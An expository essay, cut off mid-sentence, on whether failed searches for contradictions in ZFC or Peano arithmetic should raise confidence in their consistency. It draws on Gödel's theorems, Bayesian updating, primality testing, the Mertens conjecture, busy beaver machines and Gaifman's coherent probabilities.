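# Whether failed searches for contradictions can raise confidence in a formal system

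## Formal systems, contradictions and what counts as evidence

ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is a collection of axioms about sets from which mathematicians can derive almost everything in their textbooks. They began settling on these axioms over a century ago, and the philosopher Penelope Maddy told Quanta Magazine (2026) that "a wide range of mathematical considerations" went into the process. A great many people have since worked in ZFC, and nobody has derived a contradiction from it. How much should that raise our confidence that ZFC is consistent?

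In an online exchange, Ho-Stuart and Franzen (1992) were already discussing "statistical" reasons for believing that ZFC is free of contradiction, namely that people have used it a lot and nothing has gone wrong. Levy (2021), in *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism*, rejects this argument outright, claiming that only proof or a reliable intuition justifies a mathematical belief. In *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel's theorem, and inductive evidence*, Paseau argues instead that evidence short of proof can justify a high degree of confidence. Judging between these views requires knowing what a contradiction is and which of several claims the century of work is supposed to support.

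### Axioms, proofs and contradictions

A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. A proof is then a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a proof is routine, but finding out whether a given sentence has a proof is much harder because there are infinitely many candidates.

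The standard small example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Under its basic axioms, 0 is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and sums and products can be computed one step at a time. The rest are induction axioms: if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. There is one for each property that a formula in PA's language can express.

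A contradiction is a pair of theorems, one of which is the negation of the other. In arithmetic, logicians usually take the sentence 0 = 1 as the representative case, because Peano arithmetic (PA) proves its negation, so a proof of 0 = 1 in PA would give a contradiction. A system is consistent if no finite proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction.

A formal system that proves one contradiction proves every sentence in its language. Suppose it proves both A and not-A, and let B be any sentence. From A, "A or B" follows. Not-A rules out the first option, so B follows. The same argument proves not-B, so a proof in the system no longer gives any reason to accept its conclusion.

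### Four different claims

The weakest claim a failed search might support is bounded consistency, written Con_n(T) for a theory T, which means that no proof in T of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) defines the same notion in slightly different notation. For any particular *n*, the claim can be checked in finitely many steps, since there are only finitely many strings of at most *n* symbols. But with an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 strings of length 100, and 100 symbols is very short for a formal proof. So in the century of work in ZFC, mathematicians examined a tiny, hand-picked selection of proofs, some of them very long, rather than searching exhaustively up to some length.

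Bounded consistency can be proved without listing every string. Many theories T have proofs of Con_n(T) whose length grows only as a polynomial in *n*. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) discusses this result and the lower bounds. But the polynomial-length proofs are in T itself, and an inconsistent T would prove the same sentences. The logician Pavel Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for the stronger theory formed by adding T's consistency as an axiom. The exponentially long proofs in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) write out the brute-force search.

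Full consistency, Con(T), is the claim that Con_n(T) holds for every *n*. It is a Π1 sentence, meaning it says that every natural number passes some test that a computer can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has the same form. No finite number of successes proves a Π1 sentence, but a single failure refutes it, so a search could in principle show that T is inconsistent. The twin prime conjecture is harder to test because it is a Π2 sentence, which says that for every number *x* there is a number *y* such that the pair passes a computer-checkable test. Here the test is that *y* is larger than *x* and both *y* and *y* + 2 are prime. If a search for *y* has failed so far, a suitable *y* may still turn up later, so a false Π2 sentence need not have a counterexample that computation alone could confirm.

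A consistent formal system can still prove false theorems, though people often infer from consistency that the theorems are true. If a consistent theory contains basic arithmetic, all its Π1 theorems are true. A Π1 sentence states that every number passes some computable test. If the theory proved a false one, some number would fail the test, and the theory could also prove that failure by computation, which would be a contradiction. Consistency does not guarantee the truth of theorems that a number of some kind exists. The web page *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* gives the hypothetical example of a ZFC that is consistent but falsely proves that Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. Paseau distinguishes "consistency" from "reliability", the truth of the theorems. Evidence for the first is only partial evidence for the second.

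Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in proof assistants, programs such as Lean or Rocq in which a component called the kernel checks each proof. A kernel can contain a soundness bug, a programming error that lets it accept a proof of something false even when the axioms it implements are consistent. If a kernel accepts a proof of 0 = 1, the fault could therefore be in the axioms or the code, and finding out which takes further investigation. Levy notes that trust in a computer-checked proof rests on inductive evidence about the computer, which is awkward for anyone who demands proof, but he sets the objection aside.

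### Gödel's second theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved his second incompleteness theorem: if a theory F is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, then F does not prove Con(F), the statement that F is consistent. This rules out the most direct way of replacing searches for contradictions with a proof of consistency.

Gödel numbered sentences and proofs, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G for which F proves that G holds exactly if F has no proof of G. If F proved G, it would also prove, by checking the proof, that a proof of G exists. It would therefore prove not-G and be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F. This reasoning is elementary and can be carried out inside F, which gives a proof in F of "if Con(F), then G". If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent.

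Gödel's second incompleteness theorem has fewer consequences for trust in a formal theory than people often suppose. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would not reassure anyone who already doubted the theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theorem also leaves open whether some conclusive argument, not confined to the theory, shows that the theory is consistent, and for many theories there are such arguments.

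*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* points out that ZFC already covers all the reasoning that mathematicians regard as unproblematic, and more. Any proof of ZFC's consistency must use something further, so most mathematicians will probably never regard such a proof as settling the matter. Failed searches for contradictions are important for this reason. *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics* (Paseau, 2023) argues that evidence other than proof is the natural, and perhaps the only, way to justify the consistency of mathematics as a whole.

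In *Warning Signs of a Possible Collapse of Contemporary Mathematics*, the late Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson took the straightforward significance of Gödel's theorem to be that perhaps PA is inconsistent. That seems too strong, because the theorem allows for Nelson's doubt but doesn't add to it. If PA is consistent, we should expect to find no proof of Con(PA) within PA, whereas finding one would establish that PA is inconsistent.

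### A model with an unreachable contradiction

Gödel's theorem implies that if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when the sentence "PA is inconsistent" (the negation of Con(PA)) is added as an axiom. This matters for what any search for contradictions can achieve. If the enlarged theory were inconsistent, PA could prove that the new axiom is false, which would be a proof of Con(PA). Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof if PA is consistent.

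By a slightly earlier theorem of Gödel's, the completeness theorem, every consistent theory of this kind has a model, meaning a structure in which all its axioms hold. In a model M of this theory, the axioms of PA hold, and so does "there is a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Some element *c* of M therefore satisfies the formula that defines such proofs.

The "proof" *c* has more than 10 symbols in M, because a finite check shows that no proof of at most 10 symbols yields 0 = 1, PA can reproduce the check, and every theorem of PA holds in M. The same argument works for every ordinary number, so the length of *c* in M is greater than all of them. M is therefore a nonstandard model, meaning that it contains 0, 1, 2 and the rest, and after them further elements that counting never reaches. In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) proves the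 corresponding result for a wide class of consistent theories, including ZF set theory if it is consistent.

Nobody could write *c* down, and it is not a derivation in the ordinary sense. Still, M agrees with the ordinary numbers on every single bounded consistency statement about PA and disagrees on full consistency. All the evidence that searches could ever gather, through all of time, holds in M as well. (How much probability such models deserve turns out to matter a good deal for Haim Gaifman's way of assigning probabilities to arithmetic.)

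Researchers disagree about whether models like M should count at all. Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that when David Hilbert asked for consistency proofs in the 1920s, he meant a claim about actual finite derivations, and that the formula Con(PA) is stronger because its "for all *x*" also covers elements like *c*. Artemov describes a procedure that takes any derivation in PA and builds a proof in PA that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. The procedure works out how complicated the derivation's formulas are, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and shows line by line that each is true. PA also proves that the procedure always succeeds. This does not yield Con(PA), so it does not contradict Gödel's theorem. Grobner extends the method to ZF.

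Both of them discuss a problem, which is that a much simpler procedure passes the same formal test. It checks whether the derivation ends in 0 = 1 and, if it does, uses the contradiction to prove whatever is wanted. Artemov excludes it by requiring a genuine mathematical argument behind the procedure. But then the reassurance comes from that argument, which relies on the PA axioms that are in doubt, including induction. Hilbert's claim and Con(PA) are also either both true of the ordinary numbers or both false, so the difference between them doesn't matter to a person estimating the chance that somebody will one day write down a contradiction.

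### How much a failed search should count

Let *p* be the prior, the credence (degree of belief, between 0 and 1) that the system is consistent before anyone looks. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found a contradiction if one existed. If the system is consistent the search is bound to fail, leaving aside false alarms. If it is inconsistent the search fails with probability 1 − *d*. Bayes' theorem then gives

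credence after a failed search = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

A credence of *p* = 0.9 in a system's consistency rises to 0.947 after a failed search that had an even chance (*d* = 0.5) of finding a contradiction if one existed. With *d* = 0.01 it rises only to 0.901, and with *d* = 0 it does not change. A failed search multiplies the odds on consistency by 1/(1 − *d*). Nelson informally polled some students of foundations and found that the going odds on ZFC were only about 100 to 1. Someone who started at 9 to 1 and reached that figure through failed searches alone would have to believe that the searches together had about a 91% chance of exposing a contradiction if one existed.

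A reply in the mailing-list exchange *Truth and Consistency* argues that long experience with ZFC makes it likely that any contradiction is far from obvious, but that one might be so long or strange that mathematicians have missed it. The probability *d* that searches would find an existing contradiction depends on how much they overlap, as well as on years of effort. Two searches with *d* = 0.5 have a combined *d* of 0.75 if they are independent, but still 0.5 if they cover the same ground. Most mathematicians are also not looking for contradictions in ZFC, and any who stumbled on one would probably first suspect an error in the argument.

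Levy, following the logician Joel David Hamkins, gives a good example of a low *d*. Many clever people studied Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and none of them refuted its negation. Yet ZFC with that negation added as an axiom was inconsistent all along. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that mathematicians can miss a contradiction for centuries.

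Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to about 4 × 10^18, and Paseau explains why those cases are stronger evidence than their number suggests. Larger even numbers tend to have more ways of being written as a sum of two primes (around 100,000 there are already at least 500), so a counterexample would most likely be small. The failed search for contradictions in ZFC would carry similar weight only if we had a reason to think that contradictions, where they exist, tend to be short and easy to find.

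The prior is also hard to pin down. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a crude argument that ZFC should be inconsistent. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely will. This conclusion doesn't follow if the chances shrink fast enough as proofs get longer, because their sum is then finite and consistency keeps a positive probability. Independence is also a poor assumption here, since all the proofs start from the same axioms, and if those axioms are true of anything, none of the proofs can reach a contradiction. But someone who rejects the crude argument still needs a reason to think consistency is likely, and the updating rule does not provide one.

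The rule also assumes logical omniscience. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who knows all the logical consequences of what it believes. Its probabilities are coherent, meaning that every theorem gets 1, every refutable sentence gets 0, and the probabilities of exclusive cases add up. Suppose a program examines all proofs in ZFC of at most *n* symbols and finds no contradiction. That outcome follows from the rules of ZFC by a finite computation, so an omniscient reasoner who knows elementary arithmetic gave it probability 1 before the program ran and learns nothing from the result. Any doubt it still has about ZFC concerns contradictions longer than *n* symbols, for which this search had *d* = 0. The same holds for every *n*, so if ZFC is consistent, the only contradictions the reasoner can still consider possible are those of nonstandard length, like *c* in the model M. It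 could learn from the human record which proofs people examined, but not whether those proofs contained a contradiction.

People and computers, by contrast, do not know how the program will end before it runs, and a positive *d* expresses that ignorance. This means giving some probability to outcomes that a long enough calculation would show to be impossible, which violates coherence. The updating rule therefore comes from a theory that does not strictly apply to anyone who needs to run the search. *Logical Induction* (2016) is one attempt at a replacement. It describes a method by which a reasoner with limited computing power can come to trust the bounded consistency of PA without having settled its full consistency.

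## Primality tests and long-running programs

Nobody knows how likely a century of work in ZFC was to expose a contradiction, but for some other searches a theorem gives the probability of finding what they look for. The best example is primality testing, which searches for evidence that a number is composite, meaning a product of two smaller whole numbers. After enough failed searches, programs treat the number as prime and use it to build encryption keys.

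### A search with a known detection probability

Most cryptographic software uses a primality test that Gary Miller devised in 1976 and Michael Rabin randomized in 1980. Suppose *n* is an odd prime and *a* is any whole number from 1 to *n* − 1. Then *a*^(*n* − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*, and the only numbers in that range whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and *n* − 1. The Miller–Rabin test checks for violations of these rules.

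The program halves *n* − 1 until it reaches an odd number *m*. It picks *a* at random, computes the remainder when *a*^*m* is divided by *n*, and squares the result repeatedly, keeping only the remainder each time, until it reaches *a*^(*n* − 1). If *n* is prime, the list of remainders either starts with 1 or contains *n* − 1 somewhere before the last entry. If neither happens, *n* is certainly composite.

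Take *n* = 561. Halving 560 four times gives 35, and with *a* = 2 the list is 263, 166, 67, 1, 1. The square of 67 leaves remainder 1, although 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 is composite. (It is 3 × 11 × 17, but the test doesn't find the factors.)

Some choices of *a* can let a composite number pass, as 10 of the 560 possible choices do for 561. Rabin proved that at most 1/4 of the choices let any given odd composite number pass, so one round with a random *a* detects such a number with a probability *d* of at least 3/4. Each passed round therefore multiplies the odds that *n* is prime by at least 4.

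The prior comes from the prime number theorem. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) explains that there are roughly *x*/ln(*x*) primes below *x*, so programmers can estimate how many random numbers they will have to draw to find a prime. For a number with 1,024 binary digits, the logarithm is about 710, so about one in 355 odd numbers of that size is prime, and the prior odds are about 1 to 354. After four passed rounds, the lower bound on the odds is still slightly worse than even. Ten passed rounds multiply the prior odds by at least 4^10, or 1,048,576, which makes them at least about 2,960 to 1 in favour of a prime.

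These guarantees cover the worst case, and typical composite numbers fail the test far more often. Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved in 1993 that if a random odd number with 600 binary digits passes a single round, the probability that it is composite is at most 2^−75.

The test's reliability depends heavily on choosing *a* at random. In 1995 François Arnault published a composite number of 397 digits that passes the test for every prime *a* below 307. A program that always used those 62 values would fail 62 times to find evidence that the number is composite, and would accept it as prime. When *a* is chosen at random, Rabin's bound holds even if an adversary chose *n*.

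A theorem can also remove the element of chance. Eric Bach proved that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, every odd composite *n* fails the test for some *a* below 2(ln *n*)². Levent Alpöge released a proof of that hypothesis in November 2026, and Key Material notes that it passed several different kernels. If a number with 1,024 binary digits passes for each of the first million or so values of *a*, the failed search therefore proves that it is prime, because an odd composite of that size would fail for at least one of those values.

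No known theorem gives the share of manageable proofs that would reach a contradiction if ZFC were inconsistent, or limits how long the shortest contradiction could be. A logically omniscient reasoner would have no use for Miller–Rabin either, since it would already know which numbers are prime. But users of the test don't have to make up a probability to represent their ignorance, because the 3/4 figure comes from counting the possible values of *a*, and the program picks one at random.

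### Conjectures checked on small numbers

Mathematicians also test conjectures by checking cases in order from the smallest, without random sampling. According to Levy, Goldbach's conjecture had passed every check up to 4.01 × 10^18 + 4 by January 2022. It was still open in December 2026, when *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) used it as a test case for misleading formal statements.

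The Mertens conjecture also had extensive numerical support, but it is false. It concerns the whole numbers that are not divisible by any square above 1. Let M(*x*) be how many of these numbers, up to *x*, have an even number of prime factors, minus how many have an odd number. Franz Mertens tabulated M(*x*) up to 10,000 and conjectured in 1897 that its absolute value stays below √*x* for every *x* above 1. Greg Hurst's computations, published in 2016, extended the check to 10^16. Beyond the first few dozen numbers, the absolute value of M(*x*) never exceeded about 0.571√*x* in that range, well below the conjectured limit.

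Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele had already refuted the Mertens conjecture in 1985, without finding a counterexample. M(*x*)/√*x* behaves like a sum of many waves, one for each pair of zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. Odlyzko and te Riele computed 2,000 zeros to about 100 decimal places and showed from them that enough of the waves peak together at some *x* to push the ratio above 1.06. In 2006 Tadej Kotnik and te Riele showed that a counterexample exists below e^(1.59 × 10^40), a number with more than 10^39 digits.

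The computations were so misleading because the waves depend on the logarithm of *x*. Raising the search limit from 10^4 to 10^16 multiplies the number of checked cases by a trillion but only quadruples the logarithm. There was also theoretical evidence against the Mertens conjecture. Albert Ingham had shown in 1942 that it would force exact numerical relations among the zeros, which nobody had reason to expect.

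In *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007), the philosopher Alan Baker argues from such cases that the number of successful checks should not by itself make anyone more confident that a claim holds for every number. Every number that anyone has checked is small, and many arithmetical properties depend on size, so the checked numbers are a biased sample.

One reply is that this objection applies to any finite check, however long, since almost all numbers are larger than any given bound. Baker can accept that, because he is attacking the step from finitely many cases to all of them. His argument has much less force against modest conclusions. The first even number that nobody has checked is hardly bigger than the last one that somebody has, so size gives no particular reason to expect Goldbach's conjecture to fail there. (Levy doubts even this case, but only because he accepts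 no inductive evidence at all.)

I think a better reply, at least for Goldbach, is that a biased sample can be biased against the conjecture. By the standard estimate, every even number near 4 × 10^18 is the sum of two primes in more than 10^15 ways. The checked numbers include those with the fewest ways, where the conjecture was most likely to fail. Baker himself attributes mathematicians' confidence in Goldbach to this pattern rather than to the number of cases checked. For the Mertens conjecture, the bias went the other way, because the waves had little chance to line up at small *x*. So the value of checking small numbers depends on a theory of where counterexamples would be.

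### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists have often relied on a less systematic kind of failed search, in which many experts look for a fast algorithm and don't find one. Their evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis was largely of this kind. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. They proposed that, for some constant *c* above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

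Researchers found better algorithms, and by 2019 the best had a running time of roughly 1.307^*n*. This did not refute the hypothesis, which could still hold with a smaller *c*. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future.

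In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that both versions are false. The proof gives an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about 2^(O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)) steps, where O hides a constant factor. For every positive *c*, the exponent is below *cn* once *n* is large enough. Anthropic released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

Timing programs on real problems could not have revealed this algorithm's advantage. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version achieving the main bound is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the improvement to begin. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will beat the methods people use on such problems in practice.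 Detecting the error required thinking of the algorithm and proving how it behaves on enormous inputs.

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, published a note he had written about two years earlier on why he believed several such hypotheses. For P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, he gave two reasons besides his own opinion. Many people had tried and failed to find fast algorithms, and, more compelling to him, a fast algorithm for one central problem would give fast algorithms for a vast range of others. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two other hypotheses, he could also cite failed attempts, but he regretted lacking an equally strong second reason.

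The other two hypotheses concern 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP, which asks for the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. By the time Gasarch published the note, AI had helped refute all three hypotheses, while P versus NP was still open. The improvements for 3SUM and APSP were tiny. For 3SUM, the exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992. People who had failed to find a much faster algorithm were therefore roughly right about how hard the problem is in practice, but wrong about the exact claim they had inferred.

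Expert failure still has some value as evidence. Gasarch notes that a fourth hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes another example. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that the exponent for multiplying large matrices is at most 2.25. "Given current AI", Gasarch would have taken a few weeks without further improvement as a sign that 2.25 might be optimal. OpenAI then proved that 2.25 is optimal.

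Gasarch's few weeks are far shorter than the decades behind the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but those decades may be weaker evidence than their length suggests. Human experts read the same papers and learn the same techniques, so their searches overlap heavily. When a new kind of searcher succeeds within months, that is evidence that the earlier decades contained fewer independent attempts than they seemed to.

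### A machine that searches for contradictions

The most direct way to search for contradictions is to run a program that stops only when it finds one. Such a program can be written as a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer with a tape and a finite list of states. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol it reads on the tape determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Some machines eventually halt and others run forever.

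In 2016 Adam Yedidia built a Turing machine with 7,918 states. If the usual axioms of set theory, ZFC, are consistent, they cannot prove that this machine runs forever. Such a proof would let ZFC prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Aaronson announced the result in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, and his joint paper with Yedidia reduced the number of states to 7,910.

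The machine looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs that Harvey Friedman had linked to the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* explains that a machine listing the theorems of ZFC one by one would have needed a great many states. If ZFC is inconsistent, the stronger theory is too, and the machine halts. It could also halt because only the stronger theory is inconsistent, so halting would not by itself refute ZFC. The bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* says that Friedman's result has no published proof.

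Stefan O'Rear soon avoided both problems with a 748-state machine that searches directly for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Gödel proved that if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC. A reader's comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* gives 643 states as a later record. According to the bbchallenge wiki, the current record machines come from a compiler by Andrew J. Wade.

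Suppose a machine examines every string of symbols in order of length, looking for a proof of a contradiction. With an alphabet of 20 symbols and a generous speed of 10^18 strings per second, a search lasting the age of the universe would not finish the strings of 28 symbols. The machine would have established bounded consistency only for a very small *n*, and anyone who suspects a subtle contradiction would already have expected it to find nothing.

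In principle, running a machine for long enough would settle whether it halts. The busy beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any halting two-symbol machine with *n* states takes when it starts on a blank tape. If a 643-state machine of this kind runs for more than BB(643) steps, it will never halt. This argument is conclusive for the same reason as the primality proof that tries every *a* up to Bach's bound, which is that any counterexample would have to show up within a known limit.

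But busy beaver numbers grow extraordinarily fast. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870. Aaronson reports in *Busy Beaver Updates* that BB(6) is at least a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Later discoveries raised that bound much further. No computable function stays above BB(*n*) for every *n*. If one did, a program could decide whether any given machine halts by running it for the number of steps the function gives, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all machines.

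Even with a computer of unlimited speed, we would also need axioms that go beyond ZFC to know when the search is complete, as we would for any proof of ZFC's consistency. Suppose ZFC proved that BB(643) is at most some particular number N. If the machine does not halt within N steps, ZFC could prove that too by following the computation. It would then prove that the machine never halts, and hence its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

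A proof can sometimes show what a machine will do when running it can't. Yedidia also built a 5,372-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Alpöge's proof shows that it never halts.

### What a long run says about halting

Cristian Calude and Michael Stay offered a less demanding test in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008). They consider a random N-bit program and assume a computable probability distribution over running times. For any *k*, they show how to calculate a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2^−*k* of ever halting. If this result applied to the ZFC machine, a long run could give strong evidence of consistency without reaching the busy beaver bound.

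Part of the argument is that halting times are extremely sparse among very large numbers. If a program of N bits halts after *t* steps, then "run this program and count its steps" describes *t* in only slightly more than N bits. Most numbers much larger than 2^N have no description that short.

Sparse halting times don't make it unlikely that a given program will eventually halt, because a program needs only one time at which to stop. The probability bound assumes a distribution over running times in which the probability of very long runs shrinks at a computable rate. Drawing the program at random isn't enough to justify this assumption. If it were, then for any N we could calculate a time after which fewer than one in 2^N of the N-bit programs would still halt. There are only 2^N such programs, so none would, and we could decide the halting problem. The running times of halting programs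 have a longer tail than any computable distribution allows for.

Even if someone accepts the distribution as a reasonable prior, the result would be of little use for ZFC. There are about 10^4386 two-symbol machines with 643 states, so specifying one takes about 14,600 bits. The sparseness result then applies only after roughly 2^14,600 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps per second for the age of the universe would complete fewer than 2^119. A more compact encoding would lower the threshold, but it would have to be more than a hundred times shorter for that computer to reach it.

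The larger difficulty is that nobody chose the ZFC machine at random. Even if only one machine in 10^100 were an exception to some rule about long runs, there would be about 10^4286 exceptions with 643 states. A random machine that has run for a long time has probably fallen into a repetitive pattern. The ZFC machine, by design, keeps examining new cases until it finds a contradiction, so we should expect a long run whether the first contradiction is very long or doesn't exist. *Logical Induction* has theorems about halting that don't require random programs, but they too concern what a reasoner learns over time, and they don't give a time after which it is safe to assume that a particular machine will never halt.

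A long run without halting can be very misleading. A short program could compute the Mertens function M(*x*) for *x* = 2, 3, 4 and so on, and halt when |M(*x*)| reaches √*x*. It would pass *x* = 10^16 without halting, and nothing in its output would suggest that it was getting close. But Odlyzko and te Riele proved that it will halt, given enough time and memory.

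## Gaifman's probabilities over models of arithmetic

A program that searches ZFC for a contradiction either halts or runs forever, and the outcome is not random. Anyone who is 90% confident that it runs forever is therefore assigning a probability to a mathematical sentence. The logician Haim Gaifman worked out how to do this in the 1960s, using the ordinary rules of probability. Under those rules, a failed search for contradictions does not change anyone's credence.

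### Coherent probabilities

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already defined probabilities on sentences, but in a language with only names and simple properties. It could not express "for all", as Gaifman and Snir (1982) point out in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, so it could not express Con(T). In *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, Gaifman (1964) worked with full first-order languages, such as the language of Peano arithmetic (PA), in which "for all" and "there exists" range over individual objects.

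Let P be a function that gives every sentence of such a language a number from 0 to 1. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, calls P coherent if it meets three conditions:

- A logical truth, such as "A or not-A", has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- For any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not-B).

Suppose P also gives every axiom of PA probability 1. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so their conjunction has probability 1, and anything that follows from it is at least as probable. Every theorem of PA therefore gets probability 1, and every sentence that PA refutes gets 0. Yuan gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each possible value a probability of about 1/10, since nobody can compute the digit. But a coherent P gives one value probability 1, because PA proves which digit it is.

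An easy way to produce coherent probabilities is to give some models of PA weights that add up to 1 and define P(A) as the total weight of the models in which A is true. If the ordinary numbers have weight 0.9 and M, the nonstandard model in which "PA is inconsistent" holds, has weight 0.1, then P(Con(PA)) is 0.9.

A theorem that Yuan credits to Gaifman shows that there is no other way. Every coherent P that gives the axioms of PA probability 1 comes from a probability measure on the models of PA. (A measure generalises the weights to cases where no single model has any weight by itself, just as a dart can have a definite chance of landing in a region but no chance of hitting a given point.)

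The proof starts from the fact that P already fixes the total weight of the models of each sentence. With infinitely many sentences, there might be no way to weight the models that matches every total. For example, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on might be ever stronger sentences, each with a probability of at least 0.1, but with no model that satisfies them all. Then there would be no models left to carry the weight of 0.1. The compactness theorem excludes this case, because if every finite set of the sentences has a model, then all of them together have one. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) gives the full argument for a richer language, in which "for all" can also range over properties and functions.

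So, in arithmetic, a coherent reasoner that is certain of PA can be unsure only about which model of PA the "true" numbers form.

### Why conditioning on a search changes nothing

Let T be ZFC, or another theory whose consistency PA can neither prove nor refute, and suppose that T is in fact consistent. A program checks every proof of at most *n* symbols and finds no contradiction, which establishes Con_n(T). PA can reproduce this finite check, so a coherent P gave Con_n(T) probability 1 all along. Con(T) implies Con_n(T), so updating on the result gives

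P(Con(T) | Con_n(T)) = P(Con(T) and Con_n(T)) / P(Con_n(T)) = P(Con(T)) / 1 = P(Con(T)).

A credence of 0.9 stays at 0.9 whether the search covered proofs of up to a hundred symbols or up to 10^100. Each bounded consistency statement Con_n(T) fails only in a set of models with probability zero, and the union of countably many such sets also has probability zero. The reasoner could therefore learn all of these statements at once and remain at 0.9.

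The other 0.1 lies entirely on nonstandard models like M, where every contradiction is longer than any ordinary number. Hutter and colleagues describe a simple structure with the same feature, using only the operation of adding one. It consists of 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by a separate copy of all the integers, positive and negative. A property B holds of everything except one element of this copy. If P puts all its weight on this structure, "*n* has B" has probability 1 for every ordinary *n*, and "everything has B" has probability 0. Checking more ordinary numbers can't raise the second probability, because the exception is not among them.

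If T is inconsistent, it has a contradiction of some finite length *k*, and PA proves that Con_k(T) is false. A coherent reasoner that is certain of PA therefore gives Con(T) probability 0 before anyone searches. So if such a reasoner gives Con(ZFC) any positive probability, ZFC is consistent. Its credence of 0.9 therefore doesn't express a mathematician's doubt about whether someone might one day write down a contradiction in ZFC.

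Coherent reasoners can still learn about consistency from other sources. Suppose a reasoner gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.95 and Con(ZFC) 0.9, then becomes convinced that PA is consistent. Yuan explains that this update removes the models in which PA is inconsistent. Con(ZFC) implies Con(PA), so the credence in Con(ZFC) rises to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. But a search for contradictions can establish only bounded consistency.

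Conditioning works much better for coin tosses. In Gaifman and Snir's framework, arithmetic is the same in every possible world, and the worlds differ in which empirical sentences are true, such as "toss number 13 lands heads". Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 0.1 to a coin always landing heads and 0.9 to it being fair. After ten heads in a row, the reasoner's credence that the coin always lands heads rises to about 0.991. The evidence was informative because ten heads had a probability of only about 0.1 beforehand.

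Gaifman and Snir proved that a reasoner who learns in this way assigns probability 1 to its credence in any hypothesis tending to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. They also showed that two reasoners who initially assign probability 0 to the same things will, again with probability 1, come to agree. Both results require the tested sentences to separate the worlds, meaning that any two worlds differ on the truth of at least one tested sentence.

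Bounded consistency statements about T are true both in the ordinary numbers and in a model with a contradiction of nonstandard length, so checking them doesn't distinguish the two. Two coherent reasoners who start with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in Con(T) can therefore follow the same search forever without their credences getting any closer.

### The Gaifman condition

Since the trouble comes from weight on nonstandard models, one could simply forbid it. A condition from Gaifman's early work has this effect. For every formula φ,

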